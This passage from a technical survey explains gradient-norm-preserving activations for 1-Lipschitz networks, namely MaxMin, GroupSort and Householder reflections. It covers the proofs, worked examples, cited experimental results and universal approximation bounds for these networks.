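Given the inputs x and 0, MaxMin outputs max(x, 0), which is ReLU(x), and min(x, 0). The next weight matrix keeps the first output and ignores the second, so a norm-bounded MaxMin network with twice the width can represent anything that a norm-bounded ReLU network can. When x is negative, MaxMin passes the gradient at full strength to the constant zero, where it has no further effect. The zero inputs require rows of zeros in the preceding weight matrix, which a square orthogonal matrix cannot have.

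Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor a instead of setting them to zero, is the maximum of x and ax. A weight matrix that produces this pair from x needs a column (1, a), whose length √(1 + a²) slightly exceeds the spectral norm bound of 1. Maxout, an older activation, is equivalent to sorting each group and keeping only the largest value.

### Folding space

On a single pair, MaxMin leaves the point (x, y) unchanged if x ≥ y and otherwise reflects it across the line x = y, like folding a sheet of paper along the diagonal. ReLU flattens the part of the sheet on one side of an axis onto that axis, which makes the slope zero in the flattened direction. Folding preserves lengths on each side of the crease, although it can put distant points in the same place. For example, it maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). MaxMin still preserves the gradient norm because the gradient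 depends only on how the function behaves near a point.

The absolute value folds along the coordinate axes. A network can fold along any line or, in higher dimensions, any hyperplane by applying an orthogonal matrix and a bias first. Folding the number line at 0 and then at 1 produces ||x| − 1|, a W-shaped function with four pieces of slope 1 or −1. Anil and colleagues illustrate this with a surface made of two square pyramids. One fold can lay one pyramid on the other, and two more can reduce the remaining four faces to a single flat face, which a linear output layer can represent.

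Sorting a group of k values makes several folds at once. The values can arrive in k! orders, each corresponding to a region of the input space, and sorting maps all of these regions onto one. For a group of three, it maps six regions onto one.

A network needs creases, where its gradient changes abruptly, as well as a gradient norm near 1. *Sandwich Slice* (2026) compares a GroupSort network with sums of cosines with learned frequencies, on a target function that is zero along a plus-shaped set. The cosine model had a gradient norm of 0.998 but explained only 96.7% of the target's variance, because a finite sum of cosines has no creases. Its zero set was a circle. The GroupSort network had a gradient norm of 0.995 and explained 99.99% of the variance.

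### Pairing channels, width and cost

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels, each an image produced by one filter. MaxMin compares two channels at every image position. One common version pairs channels from the first half of the stack with channels from the second half, and another pairs neighbouring channels. With ordinary convolutions, the choice of pairing does not limit the network, because reordering the filters turns one pairing into the other.

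The choice does matter for grouped convolutions, in which each filter receives only some of the channels. Gorbunov, Yudin and colleagues (2024), in *Group and Shuffle*, trained 15-layer 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-100 with the channels split into four groups. Before each convolution, they shuffled the channels so that information could move between groups. They compared both ways of pairing channels, and also compared shuffling channels one at a time with shuffling them in neighbouring pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

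| Channels that MaxMin pairs | Shuffle moves | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | pairs | 43.48 | 29.26 |
| Neighbours | single channels | 40.46 | 26.18 |
| First half with second half | pairs | 37.99 | 24.19 |
| First half with second half | single channels | 39.72 | 25.96 |

In the best combination, channels paired by MaxMin stay together in the next convolution. It matched a network with ordinary convolutions, which reached 43.15% and 29.18% with 3.5 times as many parameters. It also had the highest clean accuracy in three other configurations that Gorbunov and colleagues tried, by 1.2 to 1.7 points.

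GroupSort implementations usually require the width to be divisible by the group size. This is for convenience, since Splittgerber notes that groups of unequal size would also work. For example, ten units could form two groups of four and one of two. A leftover unit can also pass through unchanged, which preserves its gradient but leaves that unit linear.

Sorting n values in groups of k takes on the order of n log k steps. MaxMin needs only n/2 comparisons, fewer than the n comparisons of ReLU, but its running time depends on the implementation. According to Anil and colleagues, computing the maxima and minima separately and joining the results takes about twice as long as a single maxout, while a purpose-built GPU routine can be as fast as ReLU. For larger groups they used PyTorch's sorting function and found the extra time small compared with the rest of training. The backward pass of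 MaxMin needs only one bit per pair to record whether the values were swapped, while larger groups require the original position of each value.

### What larger groups can represent

Chernodub and Nowicki decided against groups of more than two because they expected the extra connections between units to cause overfitting, but they did not test this. In *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021) argue for larger groups.

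One benefit of larger groups is lower network depth. Taking the maximum of 64 functions requires six rounds of comparisons with groups of two, three with groups of four, two with groups of eight, and one with a single group of 64.

Larger groups can also produce more bends. With a one-dimensional input, each unit in the first layer computes a straight line, and the output of GroupSort can bend wherever two lines in the same group cross. A group of k lines has up to k(k − 1)/2 crossings. Twelve units therefore give up to 6 bends when sorted in pairs, 18 in groups of four and 66 in a single group. Tanielian and colleagues extend this count to deeper networks, where the upper bound on the number of linear pieces also grows with k.

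One experiment tested the effect of group size by training networks with three hidden layers to fit functions made of 20 and 64 straight pieces. As the group size rose from 2 to 10, the largest error on the 64-piece function fell and the number of linear pieces in the trained network rose. The functions were one-dimensional and the training data was unlimited, so the experiment could not show overfitting.

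### The cone test in many dimensions

Anil and colleagues also tried FullSort in their test with a single cone. Networks using it reached the full distance of 1.00 in every combination of dimension and depth, compared with 0.72 to 0.95 for MaxMin. Part of MaxMin's shortfall therefore comes from its small groups.

A calculation for one hidden layer explains why sorting everything helps so much here. The network must separate the origin from a sphere of radius 1. With 512 units, an orthogonal weight matrix and no biases, the hidden values for a random point on the sphere look almost like independent draws from a normal distribution. Such samples are nearly identical once sorted, so the sorted vector points in almost the same direction wherever the input lies on the sphere. An output row along that direction gives a value close to 1 all over the sphere and exactly 0 at the origin, as the test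 requires.

Sorting within small groups leaves more variation in the output than sorting within large ones. The best score of such a layer is the length of the activation's average output vector. It is 0.40 for ReLU, 0.56 for MaxMin, 0.76 for groups of four, 0.88 for groups of nine and more than 0.99 for FullSort. Adding layers lets MaxMin make up some of the difference.

The cone is an unusually favourable case for FullSort because it looks the same in every direction. The result does not carry over to functions without that symmetry.

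### Distances between real and generated images

Anil and colleagues also compared group sizes on image data. They first trained generative adversarial networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In these, one network, the generator, learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. They then froze the generators and trained separate 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between the generated images and the training images. These networks had three layers of 720 units, a width divisible by 2, 4 and 9.

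The true distances are unknown, but each estimate is a lower bound, so a higher estimate is closer to the true distance. The table shows results for orthonormal weights and for spectral normalization, which sets the largest singular value of each matrix to one and lets the others be smaller.

| Activation | MNIST, orthonormal | CIFAR-10, orthonormal | MNIST, spectral | CIFAR-10, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
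| ReLU | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| Maxout | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 2.16 | 2.08 | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| GroupSort, groups of 4 | 2.31 | 2.17 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| GroupSort, groups of 9 | 2.31 | 2.23 | 1.70 | 1.41 |

With orthonormal weights on CIFAR-10, replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised the estimate by 50%, and going from pairs to groups of nine raised it another 7%. On MNIST, groups of nine did no better than groups of four. With spectral normalization on CIFAR-10, groups of nine did clearly worse than pairs, so larger groups do not help under every weight constraint.

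The evidence for larger groups is weaker in classification. In the MNIST comparison with orthonormal weights, Anil and colleagues measured test errors of 1.25% with MaxMin, 1.43% with groups of four and 2.06% with FullSort, which they describe as often harder to train. The ranking was the same with spectral normalization, where the errors were 1.26%, 1.32% and 2.94%.

Recent work has added little to this comparison. Rosseau and colleagues used only MaxMin in their experiments. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) allows any group size, but only as a parameter in bounds on the size of networks that solve partial differential equations. The main evidence for choosing a group size is therefore still the experiments of 2019 and 2021, which favour pairs for classification and groups of four or more for estimating distances with orthonormal weights.

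## Householder activations: reflections with a learnable direction

MaxMin folds the plane of two values along the fixed line x = y. In *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) make this line learnable. Their Householder activation is named after the Householder transformation, the standard matrix for reflecting a vector across a hyperplane.

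### Definition

Let v be a vector of length one with as many entries as the input z. The activation is

σᵥ(z) = z if vᵀz > 0, and (I − 2vvᵀ)z if vᵀz ≤ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The number vᵀz is the component of z along v, and its sign shows on which side of the hyperplane vᵀz = 0 the vector lies. The matrix I − 2vvᵀ subtracts this component twice, which reverses it and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone. The activation therefore replaces vᵀz by |vᵀz| and changes nothing else:

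σᵥ(z) = z + (|vᵀz| − vᵀz)v.

On the hyperplane, vᵀz is zero, so (I − 2vvᵀ)z = z − 2(vᵀz)v = z. The two cases agree there, so the activation is continuous.

The Jacobian is I on one side of the hyperplane and I − 2vvᵀ on the other. The second matrix is symmetric, and its square is I − 4vvᵀ + 4v(vᵀv)vᵀ = I, so it is orthogonal. The activation therefore preserves the gradient norm for every unit vector v, so training can adjust the direction of v freely. The derivative does not exist on the hyperplane itself, but code that uses either of the two Jacobians there still preserves the gradient norm.

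### Why it has to be a reflection

Suppose a function equals Q₁z where vᵀz > 0 and Q₂z where vᵀz ≤ 0, and Q₁ and Q₂ are two different orthogonal matrices. Theorem 1 of Singla and colleagues states that the function is continuous exactly when

Q₂ = Q₁(I − 2vvᵀ).

If the equation holds, the function is continuous because I − 2vvᵀ leaves every vector on the hyperplane unchanged. The converse takes three steps.

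1. Continuity requires Q₁z = Q₂z for every z on the hyperplane. The matrix R = Q₁ᵀQ₂ is orthogonal, and it leaves all these vectors unchanged.
2. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and angles. Since v is perpendicular to the hyperplane and has length one, the same is true of Rv, so Rv is either v or −v.
3. If Rv were v, R would be the identity and Q₁ would equal Q₂. Hence Rv = −v, which makes R the reflection I − 2vvᵀ. Multiplying by Q₁ gives the result.

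Singla and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a longer proof that writes Q₂ − Q₁ as a rank-one matrix. Their theorem also covers functions that have this form only in an open region around part of the hyperplane. Adding a constant to each piece does not change the conclusion about the Jacobians, because the argument still applies to differences between boundary points.

A reflection has determinant −1, so the Jacobian's determinant changes sign whenever the input crosses from one piece to the next. In one dimension the only orthogonal matrices are 1 and −1, so a piecewise linear activation that acts on single units and preserves the gradient norm must switch between slopes 1 and −1 at every kink, as the absolute value does.

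### The two-dimensional form

For a pair of values (z₁, z₂), a single angle θ determines the direction: v = (sin(θ/2), −cos(θ/2)). The activation keeps the pair if z₁ sin(θ/2) > z₂ cos(θ/2). Otherwise it returns

(z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ, z₁ sin θ − z₂ cos θ).

The fold runs through the origin at an angle of θ/2 to the first axis. At θ = 90° the condition becomes z₁ > z₂ and the reflection swaps the two values, so the activation is MaxMin. At 180° it returns (|z₁|, z₂), and at 0° it returns (z₁, −|z₂|).

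The table follows the input (1, 2), which has length √5 ≈ 2.236, through several angles.

| θ | v | vᵀz | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) |
| 60° | (0.5, −0.866) | −1.232 | (2.232, −0.134) |
| 90° | (0.707, −0.707) | −0.707 | (2, 1) |
| 120° | (0.866, −0.5) | −0.134 | (1.232, 1.866) |
| 180° | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 2) |

At θ = 60°, the first output is 0.5 · 1 + 0.866 · 2 = 2.232 and the second is 0.866 · 1 − 0.5 · 2 = −0.134. Their squares, 4.982 and 0.018, add up to 5, so the length is still √5. The reflection moves a vector from angle φ to angle θ − φ, so the input moves from 63.4° to −3.4°.

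Adding 360° to θ reverses v. The fold stays in the same place, but the activation now reflects the side it previously left unchanged, so the function repeats only after 720°.

At 60°, neither output value equals an input value. MaxMin preserves every p-norm because it only rearranges its inputs, while a Householder activation generally preserves only the Euclidean norm. The reflection matrix at 60° has an infinity-norm of 0.5 + 0.866 = 1.366, so the activation is not 1-Lipschitz in that norm. It is 1-Lipschitz in the infinity-norm only if θ is a multiple of 90°, so a network with infinity-norm constraints should not use a learnable angle.

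### Pairs instead of one large reflection

The definition allows a single reflection of all m values in a layer, but the resulting function has only two linear regions, one on each side of the hyperplane. In suitably rotated coordinates, this layer is equivalent to a MaxMin layer that sorts one pair and leaves the other m − 2 values unchanged. Singla and colleagues instead split the layer into m/2 pairs and give each pair its own angle. Each pair has two linear regions, so the layer has 2^(m/2), the same number as MaxMin and more than four billion when m = 64.

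*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens et al., 2024) defines the activation for groups of any size. With one reflection per group of k values, a layer of m values has 2^(m/k) regions, so larger groups give fewer regions. In a group of one, v can only be 1 or −1, and the activation is |z| or −|z|, so pairs are the smallest groups with a direction that training can adjust.

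In a convolutional layer, Singla and colleagues pair each channel in the first half with one in the second half. Each pair has its own angle, which it uses at every image position. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values therefore has 32,768 pairs of values but only 32 angles to learn. An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution between 64 channels has 36,864 weights.

Only reflected pairs contribute to the gradient with respect to θ, because the activation leaves other pairs unchanged. If the reflected output is (a, b), its derivative with respect to θ in radians is (−b, a), which has the same norm as the output. Backpropagation sums the contributions from all positions that share the angle.

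Every angle starts at 90°, so the network begins training as a MaxMin network. The extra arithmetic adds little running time. Singla and colleagues timed eight networks of 5 to 40 layers on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the Householder versions took between 2% less and 9% more time than the MaxMin versions.

The research project DEEL includes the activation in two software libraries, deel-lip and Orthogonium. In deel-lip, the starting angle is also 90° by default. Orthogonium starts at the same angle, but its code, listed in DEEL's *activations*, departs from the published definition by reflecting the pairs with vᵀz > 0 and keeping the others. At 90°, it therefore puts the minimum first and needs weights trained with that order.

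The Orthogonium code also divides the output by √2, which its documentation describes as a correction that makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. The activation is already 1-Lipschitz without the division, which only shrinks the gradient to 0.707 of its length at each layer. After ten layers, 1/32 of the norm remains, the same fraction as in the rough estimate for ten ReLU layers. To preserve the gradient norm, a user has to remove the division or multiply the output by √2.

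### More than one fold

Applying the same Householder activation a second time has no effect, because the first application leaves the component along v nonnegative. A second activation with a different angle folds the plane again. A sequence of n such folds, each with its own angle, can produce up to 2ⁿ linear regions, but a program has to compute the folds one after another.

In their appendix, Singla and colleagues construct a version that needs only one matrix multiplication. The linear piece that applies depends only on the input's direction. Their activation of order n divides the plane into 2n sectors around the origin and applies a fixed orthogonal matrix in each, alternating between reflections and rotations.

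Continuity requires each kind of sector, rotation and reflection, to cover 180° in total. As the input direction turns once around the circle, the output direction turns forwards in the rotation sectors and backwards in the reflection sectors, at the same speed in both. The output direction must end where it started, so the two movements must cancel. The 180° condition leaves 2n − 1 of the 2n boundary angles free. For n = 1, the sectors are the two half-planes of the basic activation.

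Dividing the plane into its four quadrants gives an example of order 2. If the activation leaves unchanged any input in the fourth quadrant, where z₁ is positive and z₂ negative, continuity determines the other three pieces. The result is (|z₁|, −|z₂|).

An activation of order 3 has six regions, while three successive folds can produce eight, so the one-step version cannot represent every sequence of folds. Higher orders did not help much in practice. Singla and colleagues tried both order 1 and order 2 in eight networks on CIFAR-10, and order 2 had lower certified accuracy at radius 36/255 in six of them.

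For groups of more than two values, Singla and colleagues leave open whether a nontrivial activation of order n can have 2n regions without the number of reflection steps growing with n. Rotating the whole group and then treating it as separate pairs would count as trivial, because the preceding weight matrix can already perform the rotation.

### Sorting three values takes more than one reflection

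The Householder activation includes MaxMin but not GroupSort with larger groups, contrary to Singla and colleagues' claim that it includes every GroupSort activation. Sorting (1, 3, 2) in descending order gives (3, 2, 1), which moves the second value to first place, the third to second and the first to third. The matrix of this 3-cycle has determinant 1 and is not the identity. A single Householder activation can only apply the identity or a reflection, which has determinant −1, so it cannot perform this sort.

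The 3-cycle is two reflections applied in sequence. Swapping the first two values turns (1, 3, 2) into (3, 1, 2), and then swapping the last two gives (3, 2, 1).

Theorem 1 applies to GroupSort, but only to pieces that share a boundary. At such a boundary, two values adjacent in the sorted order are equal, and the Jacobians on either side differ by one swap. The swap is a reflection whose v has 1/√2 and −1/√2 in the two swapped positions and zeros elsewhere. Sorting three values involves six linear pieces, and pieces that do not share a boundary can differ by a 3-cycle.

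A sequence of Householder activations can sort a group of any size. For example, applying them with v = (1, −1, 0)/√2, then (0, 1, −1)/√2, then (1, −1, 0)/√2 again sorts three values by bubble sort.

GroupSort with groups of three applies a Householder activation of order 3 in the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, 1). Sorting never changes the sum of the three values, so it acts only in this plane. The six possible orders divide the plane into six sectors of 60°, and the determinant of the sorting map alternates between 1 and −1 from one sector to the next.

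### The same activation as a residual ReLU layer

A single ReLU and a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, are enough to produce the reflection:

x − 2v · ReLU(vᵀx).

The function x − 2v · ReLU(vᵀx) leaves x unchanged when vᵀx ≤ 0 and maps it to (I − 2vvᵀ)x when vᵀx > 0. This is the Householder activation with direction −v. Changing the sign of v gives the activation with direction v, σᵥ(x) = x + 2v · ReLU(−vᵀx).

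The formula is a special case of the residual layers x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b) that Murari and colleagues study, with W = vᵀ, τ = 2 and b = 0. A nonzero bias moves the fold away from the origin. On the side where the ReLU is active, the layer multiplies the component along v by 1 − τ. At τ = 1 it removes this component and the gradient along v, as ReLU does for a single unit. The only positive value of τ that preserves the gradient norm is 2.

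To prove that their networks can take the maximum and minimum of two functions, Murari and colleagues use a layer of this kind. In its simplest case, W is the row (−1, 1)/√2 and the layer turns (x, y) into

(x + ReLU(y − x), y − ReLU(y − x)) = (max(x, y), min(x, y)).

For (1, 2), the ReLU returns 1 and the output is (2, 1). A matrix W with m/2 rows, each of unit length and nonzero only within its own pair of coordinates, performs a layer of pairwise Householder activations.

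Some robust networks already use residual layers of this type. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (Prach and Lampert, 2023) tests the convex potential layer, x − (2/‖P‖²)PᵀReLU(Px + b), where ‖P‖ is the spectral norm of P. If P has a single nonzero row, this layer is exactly a Householder activation whose fold can be shifted by b. With several rows, the spectral norm sets one step size for all directions. If all the ReLUs are active, the layer fully reverses only the directions with the largest singular value, and the gradient shrinks along directions with smaller nonzero singular values.

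The formula used to write an activation also affects automatically computed Lipschitz bounds. Pauli and colleagues write MaxMin with two ReLUs, as y + ReLU(x − y) and y − ReLU(y − x), and apply LipSDP, which computes a Lipschitz bound by convex optimization using only the fact that the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1. This gives a bound of √2, although MaxMin is 1-Lipschitz. The bound is too large because the calculation allows both ReLUs to have slope 1 at once, which cannot happen because their inputs have opposite signs. In that case, changing (x, y) by (1, 0) would change the output by (1, 1), whose length is √2.

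The form with one ReLU does not have this problem. If the slope of the ReLU is s, the layer multiplies the component along v by 1 − 2s, which lies between −1 and 1 for every s from 0 to 1, so the slope restriction alone is enough to prove that the activation is 1-Lipschitz. Pauli and colleagues instead use additional properties of each activation in the optimization. GroupSort leaves the sum of each group unchanged, and Householder leaves the part of the vector perpendicular to v unchanged.

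### What a learnable angle can add

Rotating a pair, applying MaxMin and rotating back gives any two-dimensional Householder activation. Ducotterd and colleagues write this as

σᵥ(z) = R · MaxMin(Rᵀz),

where R is the rotation that takes MaxMin's direction (1, −1)/√2 to v. In terms of the angle, R rotates by θ/2 − 45°. For θ = 60°, R rotates by −15° and Rᵀ by 15°. Rᵀ turns the input (1, 2) into (0.448, 2.191), MaxMin swaps the two values, and R turns the result into (2.232, −0.134), as in the table above.

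A network with ordinary weight matrices can absorb both rotations into its weights and biases. If W and b are the weights and bias before the activation and W′ is the next weight matrix, replacing them with RᵀW, Rᵀb and W′R and using MaxMin as the activation gives the same output. Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix does not change singular values, so the new matrices still meet any spectral norm or orthogonality constraint that the original ones met. The network's width and depth also stay the same.

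Ducotterd and colleagues use this identity to show that, under a spectral norm bound, Householder networks are equivalent to GroupSort and absolute-value networks, which were already known to be equivalent to each other. They show the same for networks with parametric ReLU, a leaky ReLU with a learnable slope for negative inputs, here limited to between −1 and 1. Prach and Lampert conclude that limits on what MaxMin networks can represent also apply to Householder networks.

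The equivalence is less complete when the linear layers are restricted. Rotating a pair of channels is a 1 × 1 convolution, which an unrestricted convolution can absorb, but a grouped convolution may not be able to absorb it if the two channels belong to different groups. Singla and colleagues used skew orthogonal convolutions, which apply a truncated exponential series to a convolution with a skew-symmetric kernel. Combining such a layer with a rotation gives another orthogonal layer, but not necessarily one that a kernel of the same size can produce. In these networks, the learnable angles may slightly enlarge the set of functions a given architecture can represent.

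A learnable angle can also affect training, because moving a pair's fold takes a change to one number, while a MaxMin network has to make matching changes to two weight matrices. Singla and colleagues measured higher accuracy with Householder activations than with MaxMin in most of their networks. Most of any real gain probably comes from easier training, since MaxMin networks can represent the same functions except where the convolutions could not absorb the rotations.

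## Why GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function

A MaxMin network can represent |x| with full slope, but this does not prove that it can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. If it could not, its estimates of the Wasserstein distance could be too low. The experiments in *Sandwich Slice* use GroupSort networks partly because a theorem proves that they can approximate every such function.

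A class of networks has the universal approximation property if, for every target function and every ε > 0, some network in the class stays within ε of the function at every input. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks have this property under a particular set of weight bounds.

### Why the classical proofs do not help

Classical theorems show that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, but they set no limit on the weights, and their constructions use large ones. A sigmoid unit with a large input weight is almost a step, and many small steps add up to a staircase. A staircase with steps 0.01 high and 0.01 wide stays within 0.01 of the function x, but the rise of each step is nearly vertical. Shrinking the staircase's height until no slope exceeds 1 would leave it almost flat.

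Approximating the target function by joining points on it with straight lines avoids steep steps, but the network's weights can still exceed the per-layer norm bound, as they do in the two-unit ReLU formula for |x|. A proof for norm-bounded networks therefore has to construct a network in which every layer satisfies the bound.

### The restricted Stone–Weierstrass lemma

Anil and colleagues start from a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result on approximating continuous functions. Let X be a compact metric space with at least two points, such as a closed and bounded set of input vectors, and let d(x, y) be the distance between x and y. Let L be a set of 1-Lipschitz functions from X to the real numbers that meets two conditions:

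- **Lattice:** if f and g are in L, so are their pointwise maximum and minimum.
- **Separation of points:** for any two different points x and y and any values a and b with |a − b| ≤ d(x, y), L contains a function f with f(x) = a and f(y) = b.

Then L contains functions arbitrarily close to every 1-Lipschitz function on X.

The proof starts with a 1-Lipschitz target g and an ε > 0. It uses the compactness of X, which means that any collection of open sets covering X has a finite subcollection that also covers X.

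1. Fix a point x. For each y, choose a function f_y in L that equals g at both x and y. Such a function exists because |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ d(x, y). By continuity, f_y stays below g + ε in an open region around y.
2. Finitely many of these regions cover X. Let F_x be the minimum of the corresponding functions. It lies below g + ε everywhere, and it still equals g at x.
3. Now let x vary. Each F_x stays above g − ε in an open region around x, and finitely many of these regions cover X.
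4. The maximum of the corresponding F_x lies above g − ε everywhere. It also lies below g + ε, because every F_x does. The lattice condition guarantees that it belongs to L.

The lemma proves only that the two conditions are sufficient, although Anil and colleagues also describe them as necessary. Smooth 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily well, yet they do not form a lattice, since the maximum of x and −x has a kink. A class of networks that fails the lattice condition may therefore still be universal.

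### The norms in Theorem 3

Theorem 3 of Anil and colleagues uses the lemma to show that MaxMin networks with a single output and unlimited width and depth can approximate every function that is 1-Lipschitz in the p-norm arbitrarily closely on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The theorem uses the p-norm for distances between inputs and the largest absolute coordinate for values inside the network. The first weight matrix W₁ must therefore satisfy ‖W₁‖_{p,∞} = 1, where this norm is the largest coordinate that W₁x can have when x has p-norm 1. Every later matrix must have infinity-norm 1.

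The choice of p changes only the bound on the first matrix:

| p | Distance between inputs | Norm of the first matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of absolute changes | Largest absolute entry |
| 2 | Euclidean | Largest Euclidean length of a row |
| ∞ | Maximum-coordinate | Largest absolute row sum |

The networks are 1-Lipschitz because the first layer maps inputs a p-norm distance r apart to outputs at most r apart in maximum-coordinate distance, and neither MaxMin nor the later matrices increase that distance. Brau and colleagues describe the result in terms of maximum-coordinate distance, but with p = 2 it covers every function that is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance. The result does not apply to networks whose layers are all bounded in spectral norm.

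The bounds also affect the certified radius. With p = 2, each class score is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, but the vector of scores may not be. The gap between two scores can shrink by as much as 2r when the input moves by r, so the certified radius is margin/2 instead of margin/√2.

Brau and colleagues also write that universal approximation is known only for functions with one output. Anil and colleagues extend it to any number of outputs for maximum-coordinate distance. A vector-valued function is 1-Lipschitz in that distance exactly when each of its coordinates is, so one network per coordinate is enough. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* also uses one network per coordinate, with Euclidean input distance. If each of m coordinates is K-Lipschitz, the whole function's Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance can be as large as K√m.

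### Running two networks side by side

To apply the lemma, Anil and colleagues must show that the maximum and minimum of any two networks f and g are also networks of the same kind. Suppose first that f and g have equal depth.

1. Stack the first weight matrix of f on top of that of g, and do the same with the biases. Both networks now receive the same input.
2. In each later layer, place the two weight matrices on the diagonal of a larger matrix and fill the rest with zeros. The two networks then run side by side without mixing.
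3. The last of these layers outputs the pair (f(x), g(x)). Apply MaxMin to it.
4. Multiply by the row (1, 0) to get the maximum, or by (0, 1) to get the minimum.

All the norms in Theorem 3 are computed row by row. Stacking matrices doesn't change their rows, and arranging them in a block-diagonal matrix only adds zeros to those rows, so every bound still holds.

If g has fewer layers than f, we can add layers with identity weight matrices to g. These layers don't change its output, because applying MaxMin to a pair it has already ordered has no effect. A network with no hidden layer can start with two copies of its only unit, because MaxMin leaves equal values unchanged.

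Separating points is easier, since a linear function with a suitable slope passes through any two permitted values. Although Anil and colleagues call this step trivial, it needs care when there is only one input, because the theorem requires norms of exactly 1. A function that is 0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1 would need a slope of 0.5, but a single linear layer with norm 1 can only have slope 1 or −1. Cohen, Huster and Cohen solve this problem in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) by taking the maximum of two lines. In this example, max(−x, x − 0.5) has the right value at both points.

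### Building a W-shaped function

The W-shaped function ||x| − 1| is the maximum of f(x) = |x| − 1 and g(x) = 1 − |x|, which are themselves a maximum and a minimum of two lines:

f(x) = max(x − 1, −x − 1) and g(x) = min(x + 1, 1 − x).

Running f and g side by side takes four units in the first hidden layer and two in the second. The table shows how two inputs pass through the network.

| Step | x = −3 | x = 0.5 |
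|---|---|---|
| First layer: x − 1, −x − 1, x + 1, 1 − x | −4, 2, −2, 4 | −0.5, −1.5, 1.5, 0.5 |
| MaxMin on each pair | 2, −4, 4, −2 | −0.5, −1.5, 1.5, 0.5 |
| Keep the first and fourth values: f, g | 2, −2 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| MaxMin | 2, −2 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Keep the first value | 2 | 0.5 |

Every row of every weight matrix has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, so all the infinity-norms are 1.

### Where the proof fails for spectral norms

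Stacking the two networks' first matrices can break a spectral norm bound of 1. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) each have norm 1, but together they form a matrix of norm √2 because both act on the same input coordinate. Dividing the stacked matrix and all the biases by √2 restores the bound, but the network then computes max(f, g)/√2. The block-diagonal matrices already satisfy the bound, because their spectral norm is the larger of the norms of their two blocks.

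A different construction can sometimes avoid the loss. For the W-shaped function, start with the column (1, −1)/√2, apply MaxMin, add the biases (−1, 1)/√2, apply MaxMin again and finish with the row (1, −1)/√2:

x → (|x|, −|x|)/√2 → (||x| − 1|, −||x| − 1|)/√2 → ||x| − 1|.

All the spectral norms are 1. The network has only four hidden units because both halves of the W share the first fold. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with bounded spectral norms are universal, but reported that they had not found a 1-Lipschitz function that these networks failed to approximate.

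### How large the network has to be

The lemma proves that a network exists but doesn't give its size. Tanielian and colleagues derived explicit bounds for p = 2, starting with piecewise linear functions. Below, depth is the number of weight matrices and size is the number of hidden units.

Every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of its linear pieces. If the function is 1-Lipschitz, each piece has a slope of at most 1, so a single row of the first matrix can compute that piece. MaxMin layers can then take the minima and the maximum in rounds of pairwise comparisons, so a MaxMin network can represent the function exactly.

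For a function with m pieces, each on a convex region, Tanielian and colleagues obtain a depth of 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 and a size of at most 3m² + m − 1, whatever the number of inputs. If some regions are not convex, the function may need more than m minima, and the size bound grows with the number of inputs. A convex function of one input is the maximum of its pieces, so a depth of ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 and a size of 3m − 1 are enough.

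These bounds can far exceed the size a particular function needs. For the W-shaped function, the general bound is 51 units, but the network above has four. Ten successive folds use 20 units to produce a zigzag with 1,024 pieces, for which the general bound exceeds three million units. Tanielian and colleagues also prove a lower bound of (e/2) ln m units for functions of one input, which is 9.4 for 1,024 pieces.

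They tested the effect of depth by fitting a 32-piece function with layers of 50 units. The error fell as the depth rose from 2 to 20, and the deepest network fitted the function almost perfectly with well under half of the 3,103 units in the bound. However, they trained with orthonormal matrices, whose infinity-norms can exceed 1, so their theorem does not cover these networks.

A network can also be narrow if it is deep enough. Murari and colleagues show that networks with d + 3 units per layer can represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function of d inputs, under a similar row-by-row bound. In each network, d units copy the input from layer to layer while the linear pieces are computed one at a time. Two units compare each new piece with the minimum so far, and the last unit stores the largest minimum found.

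### From pieces to approximation error

To approximate a 1-Lipschitz function on the interval from 0 to 1, one can join its values at points ε apart with straight lines. The result is 1-Lipschitz, lies within ε of the function and has about 1/ε pieces. The size of the GroupSort network is therefore of order 1/ε² in general, and 1/ε if the function is convex.

For m pieces and groups of k units, Tanielian and colleagues give a size of (m² − 1)/(k − 1), and conclude that groups of 1/ε units reduce the size to order 1/ε. Their formula counts groups, each of which contains k units. The table gives the number of groups and the number of units for ε = 1/16, where m = 16.

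| Group size | Depth | Groups | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 255 | 510 |
| 4 | 5 | 85 | 340 |
| 16 | 3 | 17 | 272 |

This construction uses at least m² units, so the number of units stays at order 1/ε² for every group size. Larger groups remove most of the depth but less than half of the units.

For d inputs between 0 and 1, Tanielian and colleagues give a network size of order (2√d/ε)^(d²). They divide the input space into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles, and interpolate the target function linearly on each. Their proof does not show that the interpolation is 1-Lipschitz, and it isn't always. For example, a 1-Lipschitz function can take the values 0, 1 and 1 at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, but the plane through those values has a slope of 1.155.

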